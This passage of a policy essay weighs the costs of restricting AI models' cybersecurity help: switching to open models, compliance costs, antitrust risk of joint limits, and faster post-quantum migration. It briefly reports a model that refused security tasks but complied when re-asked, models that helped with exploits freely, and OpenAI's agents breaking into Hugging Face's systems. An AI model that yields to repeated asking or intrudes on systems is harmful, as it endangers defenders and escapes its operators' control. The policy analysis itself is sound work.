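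Customers who run into a restriction can therefore switch to an open model, and many companies already use open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's programming interface was handling at the end of March. The comparison is uneven because the OpenAI figure is months older. Price also seems to be a large part of the attraction, so these figures are weak evidence of how many customers left because a model refused to help them.

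Whether restrictions drive customers away depends on what they would get elsewhere. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 less capable at cybersecurity than Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when Fable blocks a request, so on ability alone a blocked user has no reason to switch to GLM-5.2. But Opus 4.8 may block the request too, and a penetration tester may then reasonably prefer a weaker model that will help. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused security tasks but complied when testers asked again a few times. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 would help with exploits and attacks without objection.

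Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Open models can also run on a user's own computers, so a hospital, for example, can use one without letting an AI company retain its data.

Complying with restrictions would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. If clearances, secure offices and monitoring cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its annual revenue, which Cloutier and colleagues put above $65 billion. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. A large firm can also set up a separate American team for restricted work, and it may benefit from favoured access to the strongest models. Exempting small firms would remove this burden but give customers and attackers more unrestricted models to choose from.

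Delays add to these costs. VandeHei also reported that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. A company waiting for approval can lose sales to one that doesn't need it, which gives developers a commercial reason to want the same limits for everyone.

### Agreements between competitors

If every leading company adopted the same limits, none would lose customers to the others by being careful. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press covered the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

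Companies that independently reach the same decision don't break this law, so the subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Public statements in favour of a slowdown are weak evidence of an agreement. The cryptography pauses look fairly safe for the same reason, if each company answered the NSA separately. The December pledge by Anthropic and OpenAI is somewhat closer to an agreement, since two competitors jointly announced the same limit on their products.

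A good motive may not be enough to defend such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. An informal request from officials may not help either. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Court held that the government's informal approval did not excuse price-fixing. Both cases concerned prices, however, and a promise not to help break widely used ciphers leaves companies free to compete on price and almost everything else. A court would probably treat it more leniently, but a cautious lawyer might still tell a company not to discuss the details with its rivals. A shared limit needs those details, including which ciphers it covers and who may test them.

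Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could describe a permitted agreement, such as a common list of protected ciphers with no discussion of prices or release dates. Unlike a statute, it wouldn't bind a judge in a private lawsuit. It also couldn't bring the developers of Chinese open-weight models into the agreement, so even a lawful agreement would last only as long as its members' lead over those developers.

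### Shortening the repair instead

Defenders can change another date in the exposure formula, the date they finish replacing their encryption. An organisation that finishes at the start of 2029 instead of 2031 cuts its exposure by two years under every estimate in the table, while the shortest and longest estimates of the lead differ by only nine months. Faster replacement also works whether or not rivals comply with restrictions, and it protects against quantum computers.

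Eight large technology companies signed OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* on December 2, promising to help organisations and governments make the change but setting no date. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadlines forward by several years. A small hospital with old equipment will find it much harder to move early, so giving such organisations money and engineers may do more good than another month of secrecy.

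Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* studied security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Blocking the same request in Claude or GPT wouldn't have stopped an attacker who had downloaded GLM-5.3, but delivering the fixes sooner would have given the attacker less time to use the exploits.

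Defenders can speed up only so much. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that strained the specialists who respond to attacks. If repair teams are already at their limit, it can be valuable to delay attackers from learning of the next set of flaws by a few months, provided the teams learn about the flaws in that time.
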